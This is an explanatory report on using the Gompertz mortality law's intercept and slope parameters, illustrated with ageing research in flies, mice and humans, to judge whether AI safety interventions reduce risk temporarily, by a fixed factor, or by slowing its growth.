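# Slope and Intercept: Using the Gompertz Mortality Curve to Judge Which AI Safety Interventions Reduce Risk Lastingly

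## The mortality curve and its two parameters

A safety intervention is any measure meant to reduce harmful failures of AI, such as a training method, a filter on a model's outputs, a research programme, a pause or a rule. Suppose that two interventions each halve the number of failures this quarter, and that the underlying risk is growing. One may hold failures at half of what they would otherwise have been, while the total keeps climbing as fast as before. The other may have slowed the climb, so that its benefit grows every quarter. The second would deserve far more credit, but an evaluator could not tell them apart from a single quarter's count.

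Biologists who study ageing have a similar problem. In many animals, including humans, the risk of dying rises exponentially with age. A drug or diet that lengthens life may have slowed that rise, or it may have lowered the risk by the same factor at every age. Biologists can't tell which from average lifespan alone, so they fit a curve called the Gompertz law to the ages at which animals die. Its two parameters are the intercept, which sets how high the curve starts, and the slope, which sets how fast it rises. No published work appears to apply this split by name to AI safety interventions, so this report has to draw on related research: hazard models of AI catastrophe, survival analyses of AI agents, and studies of training and robustness.

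### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate, μ, is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that failure has not happened yet. For an animal, failure means death. Few people die at the age of 101 because few live that long, but those who do face a very high hazard rate. The textbook chapter *Basic facts of aging* puts it at about 50% a year beyond the age of 100.

Survival, S, is the share of a group that has not failed by a given time. Cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. Survival over that period is S = e^(−H), so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−H).

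A system with a hazard rate of 0.1 per year in its first year, 0.2 in its second and 0.4 in its third has a cumulative hazard H of 0.7 over the three years. Its probability of failing in that time is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. The probability is lower than H because a system that fails in the first year is no longer there to fail in the third. The two are close when H is small. After one year, H is 0.1 and the probability of failure is 9.5%.

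The simplest case is a constant hazard rate. *Basic facts of aging* illustrates it with imaginary organisms that predators kill at the same rate whatever their age. Their numbers fall exponentially, as in radioactive decay, and an old organism has the same prospects as a young one. At least by their death statistics, these organisms do not age. Human survival, by contrast, stays nearly flat for decades and then drops, because the hazard rate rises with age.

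### The Gompertz law

The Gompertz law states that the hazard rate grows exponentially with age x:

μ(x) = αe^(βx)

Here α is the hazard rate at age zero and β governs how fast it grows. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln μ(x) = ln α + βx

which is a straight line. Anyone who plots the hazard rate on a logarithmic scale against age should see that line, with ln α as its intercept and β as its slope. The time in which the hazard rate doubles is ln 2 divided by β, or roughly 0.69/β, and it is the same at every age. The cumulative hazard from age zero to age x is (α/β)(e^(βx) − 1).

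*A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the law to the death rates of American men for 2010 to 2019 and obtains an α of about 0.000058 and a β of about 0.085, with age in years. The doubling time is therefore a little over eight years. The fitted hazard rate is 1.7 deaths per thousand men per year at age 40 and 52 per thousand at age 80, thirty times as high. Integrating the hazard rate between those ages gives an H of 0.59, so a man of 40 has about a 55% chance of reaching 80.

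The two parameters affect the line differently. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015), a commentary on Gompertz's original paper, plots a baseline curve, one with a doubled α, and one with a larger β. With age in years, the three hazard rates are as follows.

| Age | Baseline (α = 0.01, β = 0.10) | Doubled α (α = 0.02, β = 0.10) | Larger β (α = 0.01, β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
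| 10 | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.148 | 0.201 |
| 30 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.900 |

Doubling α raises the whole line by the same distance, so it stays parallel to the baseline. This is an intercept shift. A larger β makes the line steeper without changing its starting point, which is a slope change. The steeper line starts below the raised one, crosses it just before age 14 and stays above it afterward. Someone who measured both groups only at the crossing would find identical hazard rates and couldn't tell the two changes apart, and an evaluator of safety interventions faces the same problem.

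The value of α depends on where age zero is set. HAGR's *Estimating the Rate of Ageing*, a guide from a set of online databases on the genetics of ageing, compares two hypothetical groups of mice. The controls have a hazard rate of 0.0022e^(2.82x) and the treated mice 0.0029e^(1.64x). Judged by α alone, the treated mice are worse off. But at a quarter of a year old, the starting age that the guide uses for mice, the two hazard rates are almost the same, at 0.0045 and 0.0044. By the age of two years, the controls' hazard rate is eight times that of the treated mice. An intercept therefore means little without the age at which it applies. Animals have a natural zero at birth or maturity, but a risk that rises with something other than age may have none.

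### From annuities to the biology of ageing

The law began as a tool for pricing annuities and life insurance. In *On the nature of the function expressive of the law of human mortality* (1825), Benjamin Gompertz wanted to replace long tables of deaths with a formula. He supposed that people lose a fixed proportion of their remaining power to resist death in each small interval of time. If the risk of death is the inverse of that power, it grows exponentially. Gompertz acknowledged that he arrived at this hypothesis by studying the tables, and he justified it by how well it fitted them.

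Gompertz wrote the law in terms of survivors, not hazard rates. The number of people alive at age x is d·g^(q^x), where d, g and q are constants. In modern notation, q is e^β and ln g is −α/β. One of his checks used Deparcieux's table for ages 15 to 55. He chose the constants to match the table at 15, 35 and 55, which left ages 25 and 45 to test the formula. At 25 the formula gave 773 survivors, compared with 774 in the table. At 45 it gave about ten fewer than the table's 622. That is a good fit for such a short formula, though it covers only part of life, and Gompertz claimed no more than that. The version with α and β came a century later, and Kirkwood traces it to a 1928 paper by Greenwood.

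Gompertz also suggested that death might have two causes that operate together. One was chance, which kills "without previous disposition to death or deterioration". The other was deterioration, a growing inability to withstand destruction. If chance were the only cause, he reasoned, young and old would die at the same rate, and a life of any age would be worth the same to an insurer.

His formula had no separate place for the first cause. The actuary William Makeham supplied one in 1860. According to his obituary, *The late William Matthew Makeham* (1892), he used three sets of mortality tables to show that the facts departed from Gompertz's law, and proposed to mend it by adding a constant quantity. In terms of the hazard rate, the result is the Gompertz–Makeham law:

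μ(x) = αe^(βx) + γ

The constant γ is the part of the hazard rate that does not depend on age. It is easy to confuse with α, since writers describe both as unrelated to ageing. Halving α halves the exponential term, so the absolute benefit grows with age, whereas halving γ removes the same small amount at every age. *Basic facts of aging* puts deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide in early adulthood at about 3 per 10,000 people a year, which is most of the hazard rate at age 20. If that rate stayed the same, it would be less than 1% of the 520 per 10,000 that the American curve gives at age 80.

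For more than a century, the law was used mainly by actuaries. According to Kirkwood, its use in the biology of ageing owes much to George Sacher, a biophysicist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States who came to the subject by studying how radiation affects lifespan. In 1977 Sacher plotted the logarithm of the death rate against age for a range of mammals and compared the slopes. The death rate doubled every 220 days in the house mouse and every 3,100 days, or about eight and a half years, in humans, represented by white American women in 1969.

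The human doubling time is fairly stable, at about eight years, but the mouse doubling time varies more. *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice* (de Magalhães, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) fitted the Gompertz law to published lifespan experiments and found doubling times from 0.09 to 0.87 years in the genetically unaltered control groups. A group of 42 males near the middle of the range had a doubling time of 0.27 years. Some of this variation comes from differences in housing and breeding, and some from small group sizes, of a few dozen animals or fewer. Even the longest of these doubling times is far shorter than the human one. Over two years, the hazard rate of a mouse with a doubling time of 0.27 years multiplies by about 170, while an adult human's rises by about a fifth.

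The law has limits at both ends of life. It does not describe infancy, when the hazard rate is high and falling. Gompertz himself noticed that the rate stopped rising in old age in a table for the city of Carlisle, where about a quarter of the survivors died each year from age 92 onwards. The law also does not hold for all species. The hazard rate of the freshwater animal *Hydra* seems not to rise with age, and in some trees it falls.

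One of the better explanations for why so many species follow the law comes from engineering. Kirkwood describes a model by Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova in which an organism consists of several vital blocks, each made up of interchangeable parts that the organism cannot replace. A block fails only when its last part has failed, and the organism dies when any block fails. Early in life, the spare parts absorb the damage. As they run out, the hazard rate climbs, at first exponentially. If there are no spares, the first broken part is fatal and the hazard rate stays constant. If the parts are nearly free of defects at the start, the hazard rate may rise as a power of age instead. The exponential form thus depends on how a system is built and on the flaws it starts with, so nobody can assume it for a new kind of system without looking at the data.

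### The traditional reading

Biologists have traditionally taken β to measure the rate of ageing and α to measure a vulnerability to death unrelated to ageing. Sacher called the intercept a "vulnerability parameter" because it captured susceptibility to disease before ageing set in. HAGR uses the same division, with the doubling time as the measure of ageing. The argument for this division rests partly on definition. If ageing is defined as the rise in the death rate with time, then the speed of that rise must be the rate of ageing, and the initial death rate must measure something else.

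There is also evidence that β is nearly constant across populations. Kirkwood recounts a comparison by Jones of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates. Death rates early in life differed greatly, but after the age of 40 mortality doubled around every eight years in each population. Australians held in Japanese prisoner-of-war camps in 1945 had far higher death rates than civilians at home, but their death rates rose with age at the same pace. This suggests that the camps made men of every age more likely to die without making them age faster. The constancy is not perfect, since a later study of historical populations found that generations with higher mortality early in life tended to have a lower β.

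Biologists use this reading to decide which treatments slow ageing. When de Magalhães and colleagues applied it to 54 genetic changes known to lengthen or shorten the lives of mice, only seven altered the slope in the direction expected from their effect on lifespan. The researchers concluded that most of the others worked through mortality unrelated to ageing. That conclusion depends on the meaning assigned to β, which is now disputed. Zhang and Gems (2026), in *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*, followed individual roundworms through life and argue that the traditional interpretation has the two parameters the wrong way round.

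## How much risk each kind of change removes

Whatever α and β turn out to mean in biology, α multiplies the hazard rate at every age. If α halves, the hazard rate is half of what it would otherwise have been, both next month and ten years from now. The word "intercept" can mislead an evaluator into thinking that α matters only at the start, so that lowering it gives a single reduction which later growth wipes out.

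A temporary cut lowers the hazard rate for a limited period, after which the rate returns to its old curve. An evaluator who wants to credit lasting benefits has to distinguish between temporary cuts, intercept shifts, and slope changes.

### Three effects on the logarithmic plot

Suppose a company assigns extra staff to review an AI system's outputs for one year, and they catch half of the harmful failures. The straight line of the Gompertz law drops by ln 2, or about 0.69, and runs parallel to the old line for those 12 months. The cut is temporary. When the staff leave, the line jumps back up to where it would have been without them.

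Now suppose the company installs a filter that catches half of the failures, even as the underlying risk grows. The line drops by the same 0.69 and stays parallel to the old line, which makes this an intercept shift. With a slope change, the gap between the lines instead starts at zero and keeps widening.

Medical statisticians often describe such effects with a hazard ratio, the treated group's hazard rate divided by the untreated group's. If the ratio is the same at all times, the hazards are "proportional", which *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (Stroustrup, 2018) describes as a vertical shift of the curve on the logarithmic plot. An intercept shift therefore has a constant hazard ratio. With a temporary cut, the ratio is below one and later returns to one, while with a slope change it starts at one and falls steadily.

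Real effects can be messier. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference*, an epidemiology paper on study design, gives the example of combined hormone replacement therapy. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was above one at first and below one later, while the ratio for breast cancer grew with the length of treatment.

The filter and the extra reviewers would produce identical results throughout the first year. An analyst who assumes proportional hazards will still report a lasting benefit in both cases, because the assumption itself implies one. Gregory and colleagues (1997) make this point about cancer trials in *Cautionary tales of survival analysis*. Under proportional hazards, lower mortality soon after treatment implies a medium- and long-term benefit too, so analysts can treat a large group followed briefly as being as informative as a small group followed for years.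 Gregory and colleagues advise caution about using the assumption to compare long-term effects.

### A worked example

The size of each effect depends on the cumulative hazard, whose formula comes from integrating the Gompertz law. The integral of αe^(βu) is (α/β)e^(βu), and subtracting its value at age zero from its value at age x gives

H(x) = (α/β)(e^(βx) − 1)

An imaginary AI system starts with a hazard rate of 0.1% a month, which doubles every six months. α is 0.001 and β is ln 2 divided by 6, or about 0.1155 per month, so α/β is about 0.00866. The exponential term e^(βx) equals 2^(x/6). By month 24 it has doubled four times, to 16, so the cumulative hazard H is 0.00866 × 15, or 0.13. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.13), or 12.2%. By month 48 the exponential term is 256, H is 2.21 and the probability is 89.0%.

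Three interventions are available at month zero. The first permanently halves α. The second lengthens the doubling time from six months to eight without changing α. The third halves the hazard rate for the first 12 months only. The table gives the probability of at least one failure by each date.

| By month | No intervention | α halved | Doubling time of 8 months | Hazard rate halved for 12 months |
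|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| 36 | 42.0% | 23.9% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| 48 | 89.0% | 66.8% | 51.7% | 88.9% |

The temporary cut looks as good as any other change after one year, but it removes almost none of the risk over four years. This is because only about 1% of the four-year cumulative hazard comes in the first 12 months, while half comes in the last six months.

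The same cut would do far more good later. If the company halved the hazard rate in months 36 to 48 instead, the probability of failure by month 48 would be 74.7%. A permanent halving would lower it to 66.8%, so the temporary cut would achieve most of the same reduction. A temporary measure can therefore be valuable if it coincides with the most dangerous period, but that doesn't mean the benefit will continue afterwards.

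Halving the hazard rate throughout cuts the risk of failure by month 24 almost in half, from 12.2% to 6.3%, but cuts the risk by month 48 by only a quarter. The proportional reduction shrinks because most untreated systems have failed by month 48, and a probability can't go above one.

Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, illustrate the same gap with an invented breast cancer trial in which treatment halves a hazard rate of 5% a year. After five years, the treated patients' risk is 53% of the untreated patients' risk, and the gap would grow with longer follow-up or more frequent events. Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing the probability of survival at stated times. This also suits evaluating AI safety interventions, because "a 22-point lower chance of failure within four years" is clearer than "a hazard ratio of 0.5".

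### How much time each change buys

Another way to compare the interventions is to ask how long they postpone a given level of danger. For a halved α, the answer follows from rewriting the hazard rate:

(α/2)e^(βx) = αe^(β(x − ln 2/β))

The right-hand side is the untreated hazard rate one doubling time (ln 2/β) earlier. Halving α therefore moves the whole hazard curve later by one doubling time. In the example, the treated system always has the hazard rate that the untreated system had six months before. Cutting α to a quarter would delay the curve by 12 months. In general, multiplying α by a factor r delays the curve by ln(1/r)/β at every age.

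*How old are you, really?* (Spiegelhalter, 2016) uses this result to explain health risks to patients. In England and Wales, the annual risk of death rises by about 10% for each year of age after 30, so β is close to 0.1 and a hazard ratio of r is equivalent to being about 10 ln(r) years older. Smoking 20 cigarettes a day has an estimated hazard ratio of 2.2, which gives a smoker the death rate of a non-smoker eight years older. Statins have a ratio of 0.91 in higher-risk patients, which is equivalent to being about one year younger. The conversion works at any age as long as hazards are proportional and rise exponentially. Spiegelhalter warns against assuming that people who change their behaviour will regain these years, since many of the ratios do not come from randomised trials.

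Reducing the slope delays risk by an amount that grows over time. If the hazard rate doubles every eight months instead of every six, it takes a third longer to reach any given level. The system reaches its original month-18 hazard rate at month 24, a delay of six months, and its original month-36 rate at month 48, a delay of 12 months.

Checking whether the delay is fixed or growing is thus a useful test of which parameter has changed. *Male mortality rates mirror mortality rates of older females* (Lenart, Kuruczova and colleagues, 2019) in effect applied this test to men and women born in the early 1950s in 13 rich countries. On average, women aged 50 had the same death rate as men aged 41.9, a gap of 8.1 years, and women aged 60 had the same death rate as men aged 51.2, a gap of 8.8 years. Most of the difference between the sexes therefore looks like an intercept shift of about eight years.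 The small widening suggests that men's death rates also rise slightly faster with age, though this result depends on the method, since the researchers found no consistent difference in doubling times when they fitted the plain Gompertz law.

The rise in human life expectancy also seems to be mostly a delay. Vaupel (2010), in *Biodemography of human ageing*, argued that the mortality levels once found at ages 70 and 80 now occur at 80 and 90. If ageing had slowed, the decline that used to take place between 70 and 80 would now take more than ten years, and it does not appear to. With a doubling time of eight years, a ten-year delay lowers the death rate at each age to about 42% of what it was, which is a large and lasting benefit that needs no change in the slope.

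In *The Rhythm of Aging*, Patricio (2025) tested Vaupel's claim on people over 80 in 12 countries. The level of mortality fell from one birth cohort to the next, but the slope showed no sustained trend once the model allowed for the lasting effects of wars and other shocks. The smallest change in slope the test could detect ranged from 0.76% to 2.67% per cohort, depending on the country and sex, and even a smaller trend would add up over many cohorts.

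The delay in the hazard curve differs slightly from the extra time before failure. In the worked example, half of untreated systems fail by month 38.0. Halving α moves that date to month 44.0, a gain of just under six months, and lengthening the doubling time moves it to month 47.5. The temporary cut delays it by about five days.

The gain also shrinks if the intervention comes late. A system that has survived untreated to month 36 has an even chance of lasting another 7.0 months. Halving α at that point raises this to 10.9 months, a gain of less than four months, even though the hazard curve shifts by six months. Changes in hazard also have a smaller effect on remaining life in older people. Using Japanese life tables, *Translating Mortality Hazard Ratios into Remaining-Lifespan Measures in Older Adults* finds that quadrupling the hazard rate takes 10.6 years off the median remaining life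 of a man of 65, but only 2.7 years off that of a man of 90.

A temporary measure can also produce a lasting delay. Suppose the hazard rate doubles every six months, and a six-month pause stops its growth. If growth then resumes at its old pace from where it stopped, every later hazard rate is half of what it would have been, so the pause has caused an intercept shift. If growth instead speeds up until the hazard rate is back on its old curve, the pause only reduced risk temporarily. An evaluator can tell which happened by checking whether the hazard rate caught up after the pause.

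### Why the ranking depends on the horizon

Halving α reduces risk more at first, but lengthening the doubling time reduces it more later. By month 12, halving α has cut the probability of failure in half, while lengthening the doubling time has cut it by less than a fifth. The two hazard rates are equal at month 24, at 0.8% a month. By month 48, the hazard rate is 12.8% a month with the halved α and 6.4% with the longer doubling time.

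The cumulative hazards take longer to become equal, because the slope change first has to make up for the extra hazard of the first two years. They meet near month 33, when each system has about a 17% probability of having failed. Only after that has the slope change prevented more failures in total than the intercept shift.

Early results therefore favour the intercept shift. An evaluator who ranked the two interventions after one or two years would get the order wrong for a four-year horizon, and more early data would only make the evaluator more confident in that order. Detecting the difference between 6.3% and 7.8% at month 24 would also take thousands of systems.

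When the hazard rates cross depends on the size of each change. If one intervention multiplies α by r and another lowers the slope from β to β′, they cross at ln(1/r)/(β − β′). A slope change that lengthened the doubling time to 12 months would overtake a halved α after 12 months. One that lengthened it to seven months would take 42 months, by which time an untreated system would have a two-thirds chance of having already failed. The benefit of a small slope change may therefore come too late to matter much, even if the change is real and permanent.

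The slope change may also never catch up, because the danger may end first. Suppose it ends at month 24, perhaps because someone replaces the system with a safe one. Halving α is then the better choice, with a total risk of 6.3% against 7.8% for the slope change. If the danger ends at month 30, the slope change has had the lower hazard rate for six months, but its total risk is still slightly higher, at 13.4% against 12.6%. Some models of AI catastrophe assume that the danger ends at some date, and on those models the case for preferring slope changes depends on how far away that date is.

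If the danger never ends and the hazard rate keeps doubling, both interventions only delay failure. By month 60, the probability of failure is 98.8% with a halved α and 87.5% with a slower doubling time. The value of the delay depends on what people do with the extra time.

### Stretching time

There is another way to slow things down, and it is easy to confuse with lowering β. Suppose that an intervention makes everything happen more slowly, as if someone had stretched the time axis. If S₀(x) is the untreated survival curve, the treated one is S₀(θx), where θ is less than one. Statisticians call this an accelerated failure time model, a confusing name when the treatment delays failure. The corresponding hazard rate is

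θμ(θx) = θαe^(θβx)

When everything runs slower, both parameters shrink by the same factor. The slope falls because the curve takes longer to rise, and the intercept falls because α is a rate per unit of time and fewer failures happen each month.

Goldstein and Cassidy (2010), in *How slowing senescence changes life expectancy*, call this model "death-delaying". They reserve "senescence-slowing" for a hazard rate of μ(θx), which starts at the same level as the untreated curve but follows it at a slower pace. Under the Gompertz law, this changes only β. When Zhang and Gems plot the effect of a lower β, the new survival curve is only approximately a stretched version of the original, because α is unchanged.

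In the worked example, lengthening the doubling time from six months to eight corresponds to a θ of 0.75. If the intervention stretches time, α also falls, from 0.1% to 0.075% a month. The probability of failure by month 48 is then 42.0%, the same as by month 36 without the intervention. If only β changes, it is 51.7%. With time stretched, the probability of failure falls below that of halving α around month 21, about a year sooner than when only β changes. By month 24 it is 5.9%, compared with 6.3% for halving α.

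An evaluator who finds that both α and β have fallen may conclude that the intervention did two separate things, when a single slowdown would explain both. The evaluator can check this by comparing the ratio α/β before and after the intervention, since stretching time leaves it unchanged. In *How Many Molecular Mechanisms Must Be Altered Simultaneously to Slow Aging*, Stroustrup (2019) reports that changes in diet, body temperature and several genetic pathways all stretch the lifespans of the roundworm *C. elegans* in this way.

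Goldstein and Cassidy compared the models using the death rates of Swedish women in 2007. At 30, these women could expect to live another 53.5 years. A 20% cut in the death rate at every age would raise that to 55.4 years. Slowing senescence by 20% would raise it to 64.3, and stretching time by 20% would raise it to 66.7. The slope change thus adds more than five times as many years as the intercept shift. Stretching time, which lowers the intercept as well as the slope, adds only a little more than the slope change alone.

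The advantage is so large because deaths in modern Sweden cluster at high ages. Goldstein and Cassidy measure this with life-table entropy, which is close to zero when nearly everyone dies at the same age and equals one when the hazard rate is constant. A small percentage cut in the hazard rate raises life expectancy by that percentage multiplied by the entropy. Slowing senescence by the same percentage raises it by the percentage multiplied by one minus the entropy. For the Swedish women of 2007, the entropy was 0.16, which gives slowing senescence an advantage of about five to one. Among adults in 19th-century Sweden, it was about 0.3, and the advantage was only two or three to one. Goldstein and Cassidy put the entropy at about 0.1 to 0.2 in today's low-mortality countries, and at the bottom of that range the advantage is nearly ten to one. If the hazard rate is constant, there is no rise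 to slow, so an evaluator would need to show that a risk is growing before giving extra credit for a change in slope.

These comparisons treat a 20% change in one parameter as equally hard to achieve as a 20% change in the other. Goldstein and Cassidy point out that this may not be true, and that spending the same money on lowering the level of mortality might do more good.

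## Which treatments move the slope and which the intercept

Fruit flies can't regulate their temperature, so in a cool room nearly every process in their bodies runs more slowly. They live longer, and their death rate rises more gently with age. They also live longer on a restricted diet, but in that case their death rate starts lower and rises about as steeply as usual. *The new biology of ageing* (Partridge, 2010) treats cold as the benchmark for slowing ageing in flies and suggests that dietary restriction lengthens life by a different mechanism.

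Mair and colleagues measured both effects in an experiment published in 2003. For male flies at 27°C they estimated a β of 0.12 per day, so the hazard rate doubled in just under six days. At 18°C, β was 0.038 and the doubling time was 18 days, but α changed much less, from 0.0021 to 0.0015 per day. The cold still seems to have lowered both parameters, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two values of α do not overlap. Partridge, a co-author, nevertheless describes the effect as entirely on the slope. If the cold had simply stretched time, α would have fallen by two-thirds, as β did, but it fell by less than a third.

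The restricted diet had roughly 35% less yeast and sugar than standard food. From day 14 of adult life, females on this diet had 42% of the hazard rate of fully fed females. *Fitness benefits of dietary restriction* similarly reports a lower α and no significant change in β for female flies on a constant restricted diet.

### Moving flies between treatments

When a lifelong treatment produces a lower, parallel mortality line, the line doesn't show whether the benefit is permanent. A restricted diet might do a young fly permanent good, lowering its risk at every later age, or it might protect the fly only while it eats less. Both would produce the same line, because every fly in the group has eaten the same food all its adult life. A larger sample would make the line more precise but would not distinguish the two possibilities.

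Mair and colleagues got around this problem by changing the treatment partway through life. The diet part of their experiment recorded the age at death of 7,492 flies. They reasoned that if dietary restriction slows the build-up of irreversible damage, flies that start the diet in middle age will keep the damage they already have. Their death rate should then rise more slowly, but it should not drop. If restriction instead lowers the short-term risk of death, the rate should drop at once to that of flies kept on the diet since the start of adulthood.

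When female flies moved from full feeding to the restricted diet on day 14 or day 22, their death rate fell within 48 hours to that of females that had always been on the restricted diet. The hazard ratios between the two groups were then 0.994 and 0.998. For males that switched on day 18, the ratio was 1.04. None of these ratios was statistically distinguishable from one, so the flies' earlier full feeding had no detectable remaining effect on their risk of death.

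Flies switched from the restricted diet to full feeding lost most of their protection just as fast. Females kept a little of it, and their hazard rate was 17% to 24% lower than that of females fed fully throughout. Males did slightly worse than males that had never been on the diet.

Temperature gave a very different result. When males moved from 27°C to 18°C on day 17 or day 32, β fell about 70% of the way to the value for flies that had always lived at 18°C. But their hazard rate stayed above that of the flies that had always been cold, and the later the move, the larger the gap. Males that moved from 18°C to 27°C took on the steep slope of flies that had always lived at 27°C, but kept a lower hazard rate. Past temperature could matter a lot, since by day 32 the fitted hazard rate was about 0.5% a day at 18°C and about 10% a day at 27°C.

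In a withdrawal test, researchers stop an intervention after a time to see whether the hazard rate returns to the untreated curve. This can show whether the effect outlasts the treatment, which curves fitted to lifelong treatment cannot. Dietary restriction shifts the intercept in the lifelong curves, but the withdrawal test shows that the shift lasts about as long as the diet, so a few weeks of restriction lower the hazard rate only temporarily.

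Cold is different because its benefit accumulates. When the cold ends, the hazard rate goes back to growing quickly, but it stays lower than it would have been if the flies had never been cooled. A temporary slope change therefore leaves a lasting intercept shift. In the earlier worked example, an intervention lengthened the doubling time from six months to eight. If someone had removed it at month 24, the hazard rate would have been 0.8% a month instead of 1.6%, and it would have stayed at half the untreated rate from then on. A filter on an AI system's outputs would probably behave more like the diet, because it stops blocking harmful outputs once someone switches it off.

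### Repeating the switch

Other researchers have since repeated the dietary switch. *Dietary switch reveals fast coordinated gene expression changes in Drosophila melanogaster* describes an experiment that began with about 12,000 flies on full food and 6,000 on restricted food. Once again, flies switched to restricted food took on the death rate of the restricted group. *Extended lifespan in female Drosophila melanogaster through late-life calorie restriction* reports that the switch lowered the death rate at once even at 60 days of age, and that the slope afterwards was similar to that of flies on a lifelong low-calorie diet.

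A switch can also show which part of a treatment lowers the death rate. According to *Calories Do Not Explain Extension of Life Span by Dietary Restriction*, reducing only the yeast in the food lowered the death rate within 48 hours, but cutting the same number of calories from sugar made no difference. Lifelong restriction of both ingredients could not have separated their effects.

*The hidden costs of dietary restriction* (McCracken, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these experiments, which used more than 66,000 flies from 11 inbred lines. In the line studied most closely, flies that returned to rich food after a long restriction had a hazard rate 3.7 times that of flies kept on rich food throughout. In the first 48 hours it was 5.1 times as high. The difference then shrank, and after eight days it was gone. The hazard rate rose significantly after the switch in nine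 of the 11 lines.

These flies died younger than flies that had never been on the diet, even though it had protected them for much of their lives. McCracken and colleagues argue that this contradicts the standard evolutionary explanation, in which a hungry animal puts resources into repairing its body and should be healthier after a famine. They suggest that restriction may instead spare flies the harm of rich food.

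The result of a withdrawal test therefore depends on its timing. Someone who stopped counting after two days would conclude that the diet had badly damaged the flies, while someone who looked only at the hazard rate after eight days would miss the extra deaths. A brief interruption can also mislead. When flies switched diets every two days, their hazard rate on rich food was only about 10% higher than that of flies kept on rich food throughout, but when they switched every four days, it was 2.4 times as high.

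### Restricted diets and rapamycin in mice

In rodents, dietary restriction seems to act mainly on the slope, according to a 2013 meta-analysis of the available survival experiments by Simons and colleagues. *Comparative idiosyncrasies in life extension by reduced mTOR signalling* (Garratt, Nakagawa and Simons, 2016) later compared those results with the effects of weakening mTOR, a signalling system that responds to nutrients and helps control cell growth. The drug rapamycin inhibits mTOR, as do certain genetic changes. Dietary restriction should also reduce mTOR activity, so researchers had hoped that rapamycin would reproduce its benefits.

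The comparison gave the following changes in mice, converted here from logarithms into percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Parameter | Dietary restriction | Reduced mTOR signalling |
|---|---|---|
| α | +36% (−29% to +161%) | −34% (−54% to −6%) |
| β | −25% (−32% to −16%) | −2% (−10% to +7%) |

The two treatments did not differ significantly in their effect on median lifespan, so a researcher who looked only at lifespan could easily have concluded that one mimics the other. The evidence that they differ in β is strong, but the evidence on α is weaker because the estimate for dietary restriction is too imprecise to tell whether α rose, fell or stayed the same. The dietary results were also much less uniform than the mTOR results. Differences between studies accounted for about two-thirds of the dietary variation in each parameter.

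Partridge, however, cites experiments in which dietary restriction lowered the initial death rate of mice without changing the slope, as it does in flies. Koopman, van Heemst and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring aging rates of mice subjected to caloric restriction*, also found no consistent change in slope. They compared mice that ate 30% or 40% less than usual, mice with a genetic change that disabled growth hormone signalling, mice with both, and controls with neither, using two populations with about 40 and about 100 animals per group respectively. Restriction alone lengthened median lifespan by 25% in both populations.

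The fitted β was 20% lower with restriction in the smaller population and 13% lower in the larger one, but both confidence intervals overlapped those of the controls. This overlap is weak evidence against a slope change, because both intervals also allow a true reduction of 25%, the pooled estimate for mice. Groups of this size can show that mice live longer, but are often too small to show which parameter changed.

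The same problem may affect the genetic evidence. De Magalhães and colleagues examined 30 genetic changes that had lengthened life in mice and found evidence of a lower β for only two. Some of the other 28 may have lowered it by too little to detect in a few dozen animals.

Koopman and colleagues also question whether the logarithmic scale is the right one. They prefer to measure ageing by how many extra deaths per day each additional day of age brings, without taking logarithms or fitting a curve. Under the Gompertz law this quantity is

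dμ/dx = αβe^(βx) = βμ(x)

Halving α halves μ, so it also halves the absolute rise in the hazard rate at every age. The slope on a logarithmic scale does not change. A biologist who defines ageing as the absolute rise would say the treatment had slowed it, while one who defines ageing as the proportional rise would say it had not.

On the linear scale, the treated mice aged more slowly when young but faster near the end of life. Koopman and colleagues call this a compression of ageing, in which risk rises later and more sharply. The linear scale measures how many more failures to expect, and the logarithmic scale measures how quickly that number multiplies, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. An evaluator who credits an AI safety intervention with "slowing the growth of risk" needs to specify which scale they mean.

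### Treating mice before they age

Deaths are a limited guide to ageing in mice because cancer causes about 70% to 90% of natural age-related deaths in a range of strains. A treatment that only delayed tumours could lengthen life considerably without affecting the rest of the body. Xie, Fuchs and colleagues therefore measured how the animals changed with age, in *Deep phenotyping and lifetime trajectories reveal limited effects of longevity regulators* (2022), a study from Dan Ehninger's laboratory at the German Center for Neurodegenerative Diseases.

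They treated young animals as well as old ones. Suppose old mice with a certain gene variant have more neurons than ordinary old mice. The variant may have slowed the loss of neurons, or the mice may have grown more neurons before birth and then lost them at the usual rate. We can't tell which by studying only old mice. If young mice with the variant already have the same surplus, before any age-related loss has begun, the variant has raised the starting level without slowing the decline.

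Xie and colleagues first tracked 222 traits in male mice of one common strain, including traits of the heart, senses, immune system and behaviour. They covered six ages from 3 to 26 months. About 59% of the traits changed with age, but only about 5% of those had begun to change by five months. This gave the researchers a period in early adulthood when treatment could have an effect but ageing had barely begun.

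They then tested three well-known ways to lengthen life: a genetic reduction in mTOR activity, a mutation that impairs growth hormone signalling, and feeding every other day. Many of the apparent anti-ageing effects were about as large in young mice as in old ones, which suggests that the treatments shifted the baseline. Only a minority of traits changed in a way consistent with slower ageing.

Even that minority is uncertain, because a treatment that had a larger effect in old mice than in young ones may have slowed their decline, or the old mice may have received it for longer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations. Their results do show that a treatment can make old animals look younger without slowing their decline, but they concern traits, not death rates, so they cannot show whether β fell.

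### Radiation, internment and famine

Harmful exposures provide a similar test. Sacher compared groups of mice given different doses of radiation and found that their death rates formed parallel lines on a logarithmic plot. Kirkwood explains that this fits the idea that radiation adds a fixed amount of damage without changing the pace of ageing.

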